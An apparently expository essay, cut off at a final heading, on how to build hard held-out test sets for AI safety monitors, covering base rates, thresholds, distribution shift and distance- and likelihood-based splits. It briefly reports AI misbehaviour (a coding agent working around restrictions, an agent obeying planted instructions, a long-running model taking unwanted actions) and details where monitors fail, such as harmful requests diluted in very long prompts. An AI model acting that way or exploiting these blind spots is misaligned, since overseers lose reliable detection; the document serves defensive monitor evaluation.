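# Choosing hardness criteria for the held-out test sets of AI safety monitors

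## What a safety monitor's test set has to show

A safety monitor is a classifier that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal states for harmful use or behaviour. Some monitors, called misuse classifiers, detect users who want help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Others detect misbehaviour by the AI system itself, such as a coding agent that works around its restrictions. Before developers rely on a monitor, they need to know how much harm it will miss and how often it will flag something harmless. They test it on labelled examples, which they often make hard on purpose. How they choose these examples determines whether they can learn anything about real use from the results.

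Monitors that read text are usually language models themselves. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes two such monitors. One reads the user's prompt and the other reads the chatbot's reply, and either can stop an exchange about, for example, making a chemical weapon.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt, rather than the text itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to catch requests for cyberattacks sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest design multiplies the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) by a learned set of weights, averages the results over the prompt and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. A prompt such as "How do I execute a SQL injection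 attack" should score high. Because Gemini computes the activations anyway, a probe adds little expense. Kramár and colleagues put its cost at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model monitor's. The drawback, as Duan (2026) points out in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, is that a probe depends on how one version of one model arranges its activations, whereas developers can reuse a text monitor across models fairly easily.

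### From a score to an alarm

Both kinds of monitor produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the monitor flags an example. The false positive rate is the share of benign examples it flags. Recall is the share of harmful examples it flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't, so the two sum to one. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

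To measure these rates, developers keep back a held-out test set of labelled examples that they don't use to train the monitor or set its threshold. A threshold tuned on the test examples fits those particular examples too closely, so the measured error rates come out too low. Kramár and colleagues use three separate pools of prompts, one for training, one for setting the threshold and one for the final test.

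Many papers lead with a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a random harmful example and S⁻ the score of a random benign one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

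AUROC doesn't include a threshold, but anyone who acts on alarms needs one. Suppose every harmful example outscores 92% of the benign ones and falls below the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, but at a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, the monitor catches no harmful examples. Gao reports a similar real case, in which a probe watched an AI agent for signs that it was about to obey instructions an attacker had planted in its data. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold locked for a 5% false positive rate, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

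Part of that gap probably arises because Gao applied the 5% budget to whole tasks, each of which the agent attempted ten times. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of attempts will wrongly flag about 40% of tasks that consist of ten independent attempts. A monitor can therefore look fine in a test that counts single messages and still raise too many false alarms for the people who review whole conversations.

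### Base rates

Harm is rare in most traffic, so most of a monitor's alarms can be false even when its false positive rate is low. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will catch 90 of them and also flag 999 of the 99,900 benign ones. Of its 1,089 alarms, only 90, or about 8%, are real.

In general, with a share π of harmful conversations, recall R and false positive rate F,

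share of alarms that are real = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. The table applies the formula to a monitor with 90% recall.

| Harmful conversations per 100,000 | Real alarms at a 10% false positive rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
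|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 44% | 89% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |

The top row uses a base rate of roughly 8%, which is the share of user queries to chatbots that are malicious according to *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting an agent's misconduct before it happens. Misbehaviour by the AI system seems to be far rarer. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, and none of the highest, in tens of millions of agent sessions over five months. That is between one alert per 10,000 sessions and one per 100,000, and some of the alerts may be false.

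Production systems therefore run at very low false positive rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that their classifiers flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system, which combines a text-reading classifier with a probe, flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Since nearly all traffic is benign, the system's false positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

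None of this shows up on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and benign examples. On such a set, 99% of the alarms from the monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would be correct. Recall and false positive rate can carry over from a balanced test to real use, but only if the test examples within each class resemble the ones found there.

### How traffic departs from the test data

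Distribution shift is a difference between the data a monitor was built on and the data it processes in use. Deployment traffic, the conversations of real users, often differs from the test set, and it can differ in several ways at once.

The most obvious change is in wording. A user can put the same harmful request into a story, or append a string of characters from a published jailbreak (a trick for getting past safeguards). The topic can also change. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on benign prompts unrelated to programming, then tested on benign programming prompts, which are closer in subject to cyberattacks.

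A probe that averages over all tokens can miss a harmful request in a long prompt because the request contributes so little to the average. The attack prompts in their short dataset have fewer than 10,000 tokens, but their long benign prompts average more than 900,000 because whole code repositories surround the request. In a prompt of that size, a harmful request of 100 tokens would get one nine-thousandth of the weight. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) describes the same weakness, in which noise from the rest of the input obscures the signal.

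The number of turns matters separately from length, because a conversation can start innocently and become harmful only by its fifth message. Text-reading monitors also have trouble with conversations of many turns. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) lengthened agent sessions from 2 turns to 64 and found that two of seven monitors went from near-perfect to barely better than chance. The results on short sessions did not predict which two monitors would get worse.

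The test set also has to show whether the monitor can distinguish harmful from benign intent. "Explain how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited the Apache Struts vulnerability" is a student's question, and Kramár and colleagues use it as a hard negative, a benign example that resembles a harmful one. If a product becomes popular with security students, its traffic will include more of these questions and false alarms will rise, even though no individual question is new. *PreAct-Bench* isolates intent more strictly by pairing action sequences that carry out the same task but differ in intent. In one pair, both sequences run a university's PhD admissions, but one hides a plan to favour chosen candidates.

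Finally, the monitored model may change after the monitor is built. Duan trained probes on two open models, froze them, and then updated the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save money, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of cases. A monitor can also get much worse at its chosen threshold while its AUROC stays stable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the prompts, probe and threshold fixed and replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst case the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. The update had shifted the scores of benign prompts across the threshold but had barely changed how they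 ranked against harmful ones.

Even a text monitor, which does not read activations, can encounter behaviour from a new model that no earlier model showed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access to it.

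### What makes an example hard

A random split of one dataset into training and test parts contains little of this variation, which is the main reason why developers reach for harder examples. A hardness criterion is a rule that scores or selects examples as harder, and developers use it to decide what goes into a test set. Madras and Zemel (2021), in *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, give a scheme that covers most of these rules. They worked with image classifiers, but nothing in the scheme depends on images:

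1. Take some auxiliary information about each example, beyond the input and its label.
2. Choose a yes-or-no rule on that information.
3. Keep only the test examples that satisfy the rule. If you like, train only on the examples that do not.

For a set of wildlife photographs, the auxiliary information is which camera took each picture, and the rule keeps pictures from cameras absent from the training data. For satellite images, it is the date, and the rule keeps images from 2013 onwards. ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, uses the loss of several existing models, and its rule keeps only photographs for which at least one model gave the correct label a probability of 15% or less. The set was then filtered further, partly by hand. A monitor's developer could use the number of turns in each conversation and keep conversations with more than twenty.

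Six criteria recur in work on monitors and on classifiers generally:

- An example may be hard because it is unlike the training data, by some measure of distance.
- It may be rare, belonging to a kind that makes up only a small share of the data or the traffic.
- It may have a high loss, which means that one or more models give its correct label a low probability.
- People may find it difficult, and disagree about the label or get it wrong.
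- Someone may have found it by adversarial search, trying inputs until one fools the monitor.
- It may come from a source that the monitor has never seen, or from a later period than the training data.

Adversarial search fits the scheme least well because it usually creates new examples, while the other criteria filter existing ones. Madras and Zemel also concede that no computed rule will find every exception, because some turn up only when a person looks.

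The measured benefit of a training method can depend heavily on the rule used to choose hard examples. Madras and Zemel compared ordinary training with group DRO, a method that uses extra labels to concentrate on the worst-performing group of examples. On an artificial benchmark with birds pasted onto the wrong backgrounds, group DRO raised AUROC on hard examples by 0.24. They then built two hard test sets from a single collection of everyday photographs. In the first, an example was hard if an object appeared without its usual companion, such as a cow without grass, or the companion appeared without the object. The average gain there was 0.05. In the second, an example was hard if the scene as a whole was misleading, as judged from its captions, and the gain was 0.02. The bird benchmark alone would therefore have suggested a benefit roughly ten times too large.

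### Three jobs for a hard test

People want different things from a hard test set, and a set that serves one purpose can be useless for another. For example, a test set made up entirely of harmful conversations that the current monitor misses is an excellent list of failures to fix. But it can't be used to estimate the monitor's miss rate, which is 100% on this set by construction. It also can't show whether another monitor is better overall, because any other monitor that catches even one of these conversations will score higher than the current one.

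Estimating the deployment error rate is the most demanding job. A criterion succeeds if the false positive and miss rates on the examples it selects, at the threshold in use, are close to those on deployment traffic, either directly or after a correction such as weighting the results by traffic share. False positive rates can often be measured without a hardness criterion, by sampling real traffic at random. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that on 5,000 random conversations from Claude's traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Deliberately hard benign examples would have given a worse estimate. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* (Cunningham and colleagues) used a benign set full of prompts that merely sound harmful, and warns that false positive rates on it should be much higher than on typical users. *Evaluating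 Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives a similar warning about detectors of deepfake fraud.

The miss rate is harder to estimate. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, 5,000 random conversations contain about five harmful ones, too few for a reliable estimate. Developers have to collect harmful examples deliberately, so almost every estimate of the miss rate depends on a selection rule, whether or not it is stated. A hardness criterion could help with this estimation, but this is also where a bad one does the most harm.

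A test set has less to show if it is used only to rank competing monitors. Error rates on the hard set can be far higher than in deployment, as long as the monitor that does better on it also does better on deployment traffic at the same false positive rate. Even this isn't guaranteed. Kramár and colleagues found that no single method was best across all their test sets, and some of the reversals were large. One early probe design missed 8% of attacks hidden in very long prompts and 42% of known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model prompted to act as a monitor, missed 55% and 11%. A developer with only one of these test sets would have chosen a monitor that did much worse on the other. Madras and Zemel found a related pattern in images, where models that did better on hard examples tended to do worse on easy ones. Most traffic is easy, so a ranking based only on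 hard examples could favour the wrong monitor.

When the aim is to find failures to repair, a hardness criterion succeeds if it turns up genuine mistakes that the monitor would also make in use, and if repairing them lowers the error rate there. The test need not be representative. The first condition, that the mistakes are genuine, rules out examples with wrong labels. These are a particular problem in hard sets, because an example looks hard when a correct monitor disagrees with its wrong label. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling mistakes explain some of the poor scores in their own tests. Developers check the last condition, that repairs lower the error rate in use, least often. OpenAI did so after the trouble with its long-running model. It turned the incidents into new tests and reports that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Those tests had an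 advantage over most hard examples because each started from a failure that had already happened in use.

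## The case for testing on inputs unlike the training data

When a collection of examples is split at random into training and test sets, most test examples closely resemble some of the training data. Suppose a developer asks a language model for 50 versions of each of 200 harmful requests and puts a random fifth of them in the test set. For each test prompt, the training data will contain about 39 other versions of the same request, and a monitor can catch the prompt by matching familiar wording. Its recall will look high, but an attacker who words the request differently may still get past it. Test examples unlike the training data show how the monitor performs without familiar wording to match.

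Prompts from the same dataset tend to resemble each other even when nobody wrote them as variants. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured an average text similarity of 0.635 for prompts in the same dataset and 0.545 for prompts in different datasets.

The effect on test scores can be large. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, examined models that pick out which proteins in a biomedical text interact. The dataset contains near-copies of the same sentence that differ only in which proteins are marked. When they kept all examples from one document on the same side of the split, three models scored 13 to 14 points lower on F1 than with a random split. (F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is the share of flagged examples that deserve the flag. It runs from 0 to 100 here.)

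The mildest remedy is to keep near-duplicates on the same side of the train-test split. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) does this for monitors of harmful prompts. It keeps two texts together if their Jaccard similarity, the number of items they share divided by the number found in either, is at least 0.8, and it keeps each rewritten prompt with its original. A test prompt can still share its topic and most of its phrasing with the training data. People who favour distance as a hardness criterion want to go further and pick the test examples that resemble the training data least.

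### Word overlap and embedding distance

Elangovan and colleagues measure word overlap as follows:

1. Remove very common words, such as "a" and "to".
2. Count how often each remaining word appears, so that each text becomes a list of counts.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the test example's counts u and a training example's counts v, which is cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).
4. Repeat this for every training example and keep the highest value.

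For example, the training prompt "Write a phishing email to a bank customer" and the test prompt "Write a phishing email to a hospital nurse" each have five words left after step 1. They share three, so their similarity is 3 / (√5 × √5) = 0.6. Counting pairs of adjacent words (bigrams) is stricter. Each prompt has four pairs and they share two, so the similarity drops to 0.5.

This measure gives "Draft a message that tricks patients into revealing passwords" a similarity of 0, although the request is much the same. Replacing the word counts with embeddings reduces this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar numbers.

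*StepGuard* (2026), which trains a monitor to check an agent's actions step by step, used embeddings to look for leaks between its training data and its benchmarks. When it compared task instructions alone, at least 99.7% of the test examples had a similarity below 0.90 to their nearest training example. Similarity was higher when tool descriptions were included. The paper cautions that similarity scores can't show whether overlap helped the monitor, so it also tested a filtered version of the model, which did not do systematically worse.

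Elangovan and colleagues tested whether low overlap with the training data makes an example harder, using SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Accuracy was 85.0% on the sentences with the least overlap and 96.8% on those with the most, but the first group was only 1.1% of the test set, or about 20 sentences. When the test set was divided into four equal groups, accuracy showed little trend, at 92.8%, 93.2%, 94.1% and 92.9% from least to most overlap. On this dataset, overlap affected accuracy only at the extremes, if at all.

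Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) applied the same idea to a probe in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. Their training prompts and their jailbreak test set both drew on WildChat, so familiar style could have inflated the results. They selected 412 jailbreaks that shared few word pairs with the training prompts and used attack strategies that those prompts did not contain. On these, their monitor's F1 fell from 98.4 to 95.7 for one of the underlying models. Across all the monitors they compared, the drop was between 1.6 and 4.1 points.

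These drops are small, and unfamiliar wording may not explain them. The jailbreaks were selected on both wording and attack strategy. Two of the monitors were text-reading models that, according to Mohammad and Bayazıt, had no overlap with the training set in question. The change in wording should not have lowered their scores, but they fell by 1.6 and 2.7 points. The selected jailbreaks were probably harder, so the probe's drop of 2.7 points is weak evidence that it had relied on matching.

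### Holding out a whole region

Filtering an existing test set for unusual examples works only if the set contains some. The alternative is to split the data again so that the training set excludes a whole region of inputs.

Cluster splits make the test set unlike the training data by grouping similar examples and sending entire groups to the test set. The usual grouping method, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. *ClusterDataSplit* (Wecker et al., 2020) adds the condition that the training and test sets have similar shares of each label. Without it, a drop in performance could come from a change in the share of harmful examples.

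Other methods measure the distance between the two parts as wholes and try to make it as large as possible. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that examples would have to move to turn one part into the other:

W(P, Q) = min over γ of the average of d(x, y) for pairs (x, y) drawn from γ

Here d is the distance between two examples, and γ is a way of matching the examples in P to those in Q. Suppose d is the difference in word count. If the training prompts have 4, 6 and 8 words and the test prompts have 10, 12 and 14, the best matching moves each prompt by 6 words, so W = 6.

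Finding the split with the largest Wasserstein distance is computationally intractable for large datasets. To better estimate performance on new samples, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) approximated this split in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*. They picked a random example, put its nearest neighbours in the test set, and repeated the process with other starting points.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses averages instead of matching. As Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it, one takes a restricted family of functions, computes each function's average on both parts, and reports the largest gap. The family comes from a kernel k(x, y), a measure of how similar two examples are. *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the estimate from two samples, which in words is

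MMD² = average similarity within part A + average similarity within part B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the sum of the average similarities within the two parts of a split, minus twice the average similarity between them. If the averages within the parts are 0.6 and 0.5 and the average between them is 0.3, MMD² is 0.5. If the average between them rises to 0.55, MMD² is 0, because examples are then as similar across the split as they are, on average, within the parts.

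Napoli and White (2024), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, proved that these two approaches are closely related. For parts of a fixed size, finding the split with the largest MMD is the same problem as k-means with two clusters, with distances measured through the kernel. They also give the best theoretical reason for wanting a distant test set, a bound on the error R of a model trained on part T and tested on part V:

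R(V) ≤ R(T) + MMD(T, V) + λ

The term λ depends on how flexible the models are and on how well one ideal model could do on both the training and test data. A larger MMD raises the upper bound on the test error but not necessarily the error itself, so a test set far from the training data can still be easy.

Napoli and White used a validation set to choose between versions of a model, rather than to estimate an error rate. They made the set as distant as possible from the training data, and the versions chosen this way consistently did better in new domains than those chosen using other ways of splitting the data. This supports using distant test sets to rank monitors, even if the error rates measured on those sets are wrong.

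### How far performance falls

Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, collected 31 splitting methods in one software library so that they can be compared on the same data. They tested eight adversarial methods, which are designed to produce hard test sets, on five text datasets: questions (TREC), film-review sentences (SST-2), news stories (AG News), requests to a virtual assistant (CLINC-150) and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia). They trained a linear classifier on embeddings from a frozen network, a set-up close to a probe's.

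The table gives the drop in balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) compared with a random split, in percentage points.

| How the method chooses test examples | TREC | SST-2 | AG News | CLINC-150 | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest from the average embedding | 35.5 | 29.1 | 25.8 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| Minimum cut: divides the data where similarity is weakest | 36.1 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 12.9 | 12.1 |
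| In sparse regions | 20.3 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Whole clusters | 13.4 | 6.8 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Statistical outliers | 12.4 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Largest MMD | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Label differs from most of its cluster, plus close neighbours | 34.1 | 10.5 | 33.2 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Near a classifier's decision boundary | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

The largest drop in balanced accuracy was 36.1 points on TREC, from 87.2% to about 51%. Two control methods, which should have been no harder than a random split, changed the result by at most 0.5 points. The drops also occurred in models other than linear classifiers. When Larson and Shah fine-tuned two larger models on 400,000 document pages, two of the adversarial methods lowered balanced accuracy by 11.9 to 24.3 points.

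The methods ranked fairly consistently across the text datasets. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.75. Part of this agreement comes from the MMD method, which was the mildest on every dataset. Without it, W would be about 0.62. The size of the drop was much less predictable than the ranking. The minimum cut produced a drop of 36.1 points on TREC and none on SST-2.

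None of the five datasets concerns safety. The nearest test on a moderation task is older. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, studied hate-speech detection with BERT and three related models, all small by current standards. They built their splits in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the hate-speech data and take the list of numbers it computes for each post just before classifying it.
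2. Group the posts by k-means on these numbers.
3. Send whole clusters to the test set until it holds 10% of the data, with the same share of each class as the training set.

Two methods handle the last step, which is choosing the clusters to hold out for testing. Subset-Sum-Split looks for clusters whose class counts add up to the target, wherever those clusters lie. Closest-Split starts with the cluster farthest from all the others, adds the clusters nearest to it, and fills any remaining places with individual posts. This removes one connected region from the training data instead of several scattered ones.

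On 22,317 Reddit comments, F1 for hate speech was about 82 with random splits but mostly between 0 and 25 with Closest-Split. An F1 of 0 means the model detected none of the hate speech in the test set. On HateXplain, a three-class dataset of Twitter and Gab posts, F1 fell by around 36 points, to the level of guessing or below. Subset-Sum-Split lowered F1 less, and its results varied more from run to run.

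For HateXplain, Züfle and colleagues set aside a random 10% of the data at the start. Models trained on Closest-Split's training data did about as well on this 10% as models trained on a random split, so Closest-Split's difficulty did not come from leaving the training data too poor to learn from. A split built with one model was also hard for the other three.

A word-overlap measure would also have missed some of these failures. Splits with less word overlap had larger performance drops on HateXplain (a correlation of −0.51), but there was no significant relation on Reddit.

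It is less clear that distance from the training data caused the failures. Züfle and colleagues plotted one of the HateXplain splits and found that the test posts formed a mixed cluster between the hateful and harmless regions. The model used for the plot had already trained on the labels of these posts. If it still couldn't separate them, many were probably ambiguous or mislabelled, and a new model would do badly on them both for that reason and because it had seen nothing similar.

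Züfle and colleagues expect their splits to underestimate real-world performance and advise against treating them as representative. The cluster splits in Splytters, published three years later, lowered scores by 4.5 to 13.4 points. The tasks and classifiers differ too much for a direct comparison, but holding out clusters clearly doesn't usually cause near-total failure.

Unlike filtering, any new split also has the drawback of changing the training data. Larson and Shah point out that a model trained on an adversarial split has seen fewer atypical examples, and they recommend training the deployed model on all the data. The test therefore measures the error of a monitor that nobody will deploy. The deployed monitor should do better on atypical examples, but the test can't show how much better.

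### Distant but easy

The main objection to this approach is that a test set can be very unlike the training data without being hard. Larson and Shah give the clearest example. On SST-2, the minimum cut produced two parts so different that a classifier could tell training sentences from test sentences with an AUROC of 0.995, yet accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones didn't fall at all. The training sentences averaged 7.2 words and the test sentences 15.3, and the sentiment classifier was about equally accurate on short and long sentences.

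A distance measure counts every difference between inputs, whether or not it affects the monitor's score. Length made no difference to this classifier, but it matters a great deal for the averaging probes that Kramár and colleagues tested, which can miss a short harmful request in a very long prompt. How hard a split is therefore depends on the monitor as well as the data, so distance alone can't determine it. Larson and Shah recommend reporting how dissimilar the two parts are alongside the accuracy on each.

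I think this objection defeats distance as a measure of hardness, but not as a way of choosing tests.

If a monitor's performance doesn't drop on longer sentences, its developer has learned something useful about length, but may wrongly conclude that the monitor will handle other changes too. Splitting the data by length leaves the monitor almost untested on changes in topic, tone and attack strategy.

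The results for MMD support the same point more generally. The method that directly maximizes the distance between the two parts produced the easiest adversarial test set on all five text datasets. One likely reason is that Larson and Shah measured the distance in a general-purpose embedding, which records many properties of a text, so the largest differences may have nothing to do with the label. Napoli and White measure MMD in the features of the model they are training, because those features are the most closely tied to its outputs. Züfle and colleagues likewise found that their Reddit splits needed features from a model fine-tuned on hate speech. For a probe, the natural choice would be the activations it reads, although none of these experiments tested that.

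### Similar words, opposite intent

Selecting test examples by their distance from the training data also misses hard examples that lie close to it. "Explain a phishing email to a bank customer" is a harmless request, but it shares four of its five remaining words with the harmful training prompt "Write a phishing email to a bank customer". Its similarity to that prompt is 0.8, compared with 0.6 for the real attack on a hospital nurse. A developer who selects for low overlap would therefore discard the harmless prompt first, even though a monitor that relies on the word "phishing" would wrongly flag it.

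Elangovan and colleagues found an extreme case in SST-2. The training sentence "good movie" and the test sentence "it's still not a good movie" have opposite labels but are 100% similar once common words are removed.

Examples whose label differs from most of their cluster can be harder than examples far from the training data. Their neighbours in the training data mostly have a different label, so a classifier that relies on resemblance will get them wrong. In a monitor's data, these would include harmless security questions in a cluster of cyberattack requests. On three of the five datasets in Splytters, the method that starts from such examples produced the hardest test set.

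Developers can also write such examples deliberately. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier for harmful prompts and uses pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differ by a minimal edit to improve it, with one pair for every subcategory of harm the classifier covers. Pairs built the same way can serve as a test set if both prompts in each pair stay out of training.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* rewrote harmless requests to sound more alarming without changing what they asked for. A second language model checked that each rewrite made the same request and sounded more alarming, and that both versions were harmless. This and other filters left 236 rewrites. Of 10 pairs read manually, about two were still weak.

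## The case for testing on rare inputs

Developers can also choose test examples by rarity. People who write harmful prompts for a dataset tend to write the ones that come to mind first, so unusual requests are scarce in both the training and test data. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, sorted the prompts from ten earlier safety datasets into 44 categories. A few categories, such as fraud and system intrusion, dominated, while self-harm and crimes against animals had far fewer examples.

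Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that people now use these models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment. Suppose one message in a million is harmful in some unusual way. A random sample of 100,000 messages has about a 90% chance of containing none. But the gaming platform Roblox (2025) carries 6.1 billion chat messages a day, which at that rate would include about 6,100 such messages.

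The case for testing on rare inputs is strongest when many rare kinds add up to a large share of the harm, or when one kind is far more serious than the rest, such as help with a biological weapon. A single rare kind has little effect on the average. If 1% of harmful conversations belong to a kind that the monitor always misses, they add only one percentage point to its miss rate. Rare inputs can also become common, because once someone finds an unusual request that gets past the monitor, other people can copy it.

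### Rare in what sense?

An input can be rare in deployment traffic, rare in the monitor's training set, or improbable under a language model, and inputs that meet one of these criteria often fail another. For example, a user might ask, "How can I get my grandmother to sign her house over to me without my sister finding out?" Financial abuse of the elderly is probably a tiny share of chatbot misuse, and a training set built around cyberattacks and weapons may contain no examples of it. But the wording is ordinary, so a language model would give the sentence a fairly high probability, and a developer who tested on the least probable prompts would leave it out.

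A request for a phishing email in mock-Shakespearean English has improbable wording, but its topic is common in safety datasets. An input's frequency can also differ between traffic and training data. Requests for nerve agents are very rare in traffic, but the developer of a chemical-weapons monitor may generate thousands of them for training. A jailbreak that spreads online after the developer has collected the training data will be common in traffic but absent from that data.

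Rare harms can involve ordinary wording, as Roblox's monitor for child grooming, Sentinel, shows. It compares the embedding of each chat message with examples of harmless chat and with 13,000 examples from conversations that broke the platform's child-safety rules. "Where are you from?" matches the harmful examples because groomers often ask it, but many other people ask it too. Sentinel therefore checks whether a few high-risk messages skew the distribution of a user's scores over time. A test set of improbable messages would contain very little grooming that is worded this ordinarily.

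### Likelihood Splits

Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, developed the best-known way to select improbable inputs. They score each input x by its total log-likelihood under GPT-2, a language model from 2019:

s(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the input. The examples with the lowest scores, up to some chosen fraction of the dataset, become the test data, and the rest become the training data.

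GPT-2 can score the examples as it stands, after a short prompt that describes the task. Alternatively, the developer can fine-tune it on the dataset first, so that its probabilities reflect that kind of text. But a model gives inflated probabilities to texts it has trained on, so Godbole and Jia use folds:

1. Divide the dataset at random into three folds.
2. For each fold, fine-tune a copy of GPT-2 on the other two.
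3. Score the examples in the remaining fold with that copy.
4. Pool the scores and hold out the lowest.

They tried this on three tasks. In SPIDER, a model turns a question into a database query. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In BoolQ, it answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. For SNLI and BoolQ, they split the examples of each label separately, so each label makes up the same share of the training and test sets.

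The table gives accuracy in percent, with a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the scoring model.

| Dataset | Model tested | Random split | Likelihood Split | Relative rise in error | Likelihood Split with length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER | T5-base | 78.6 | 66.0 | 59% | 71.3 |
| SNLI | ELECTRA-large | 91.0 | 82.6 | 93% | 81.6 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa-large | 84.4 | 79.3 | 33% | 78.9 |

SNLI looks worst in relative terms because its error rate started so low, but SPIDER had the largest drop in percentage points. The size of the drop also depends on the model; ELECTRA-large lost only 2.9 points on BoolQ.

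Godbole and Jia conclude that these tests are hard because models must generalise to rare inputs. Distance from the training data can't fully explain the difficulty. Distance is symmetric, so if it alone made the tests hard, training on improbable examples and testing on probable ones should be hard too. When Godbole and Jia tried this, T5-base scored 83.9% on SPIDER, above its result on a random split, and ELECTRA-large reached 96.7% on SNLI.

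Improbable inputs may also be harder regardless of what the model has trained on. On SNLI, human accuracy was 5.1 points lower on the Likelihood Split than on random splits, compared with 8.4 points for ELECTRA-large, so some of the difficulty probably has little to do with training. On SPIDER, harder database queries account for only about 3.5 points of a 15.8-point drop, which Godbole and Jia estimated by reweighting the accuracies from a random split to match the harder mix of queries.

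The method has a practical advantage over adversarial filtering, which removes the examples that a chosen model solves easily and so penalises that model more than others. GPT-2 trailed T5-base by 9.3 points on a random split of SPIDER and by about the same margin, 8.8 points, on the split made using GPT-2's own scores. A developer could therefore compare monitors fairly even if one of them is built on the scoring model.

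### How much of the difficulty is length

Every extra token lowers the total log-likelihood, so long inputs tend to get low scores even when they are predictable. If each token in a 10-token prompt has a probability of 0.1, the prompt scores −23.0. A 20-token prompt whose tokens each have a probability of 0.2 scores −32.2. The longer prompt is more predictable per token, but the method would hold it out first.

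To control for length, Godbole and Jia group examples of similar length and hold out the lowest-scoring fraction of each group. They also considered perplexity, which averages over tokens, but it overcorrected and pushed short examples into the test set.

Controlling for length reduced T5-base's accuracy drop on SPIDER from 12.6 points to 7.3, so length accounts for about two fifths of the original drop. When GPT-2 scored the examples without fine-tuning, the drop shrank from 18.0 points to 5.1, so length accounts for nearly three quarters of it. But on SNLI and BoolQ, controlling for length made the tests slightly harder.

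The hardest SPIDER test held out the longest questions, which can be picked without a language model, and T5-base scored 50.0% on it. In a pool that ranges from one-line questions to whole code repositories, total log-likelihood would sort the prompts almost entirely by length. Long inputs are hard for some monitors, but a developer who wants to test that can select for length directly and will know what the result means.

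These experiments used small models on tasks unrelated to safety. Larson and Shah include Likelihood Splits in their software library but report no results for them. On a monitor's data, the lowest-scoring prompts would often be ones that contain strings of random characters or are in languages the scoring model handles badly. Some of these could be easy to catch, since few benign prompts contain random strings.

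### When the training set has few harmful examples

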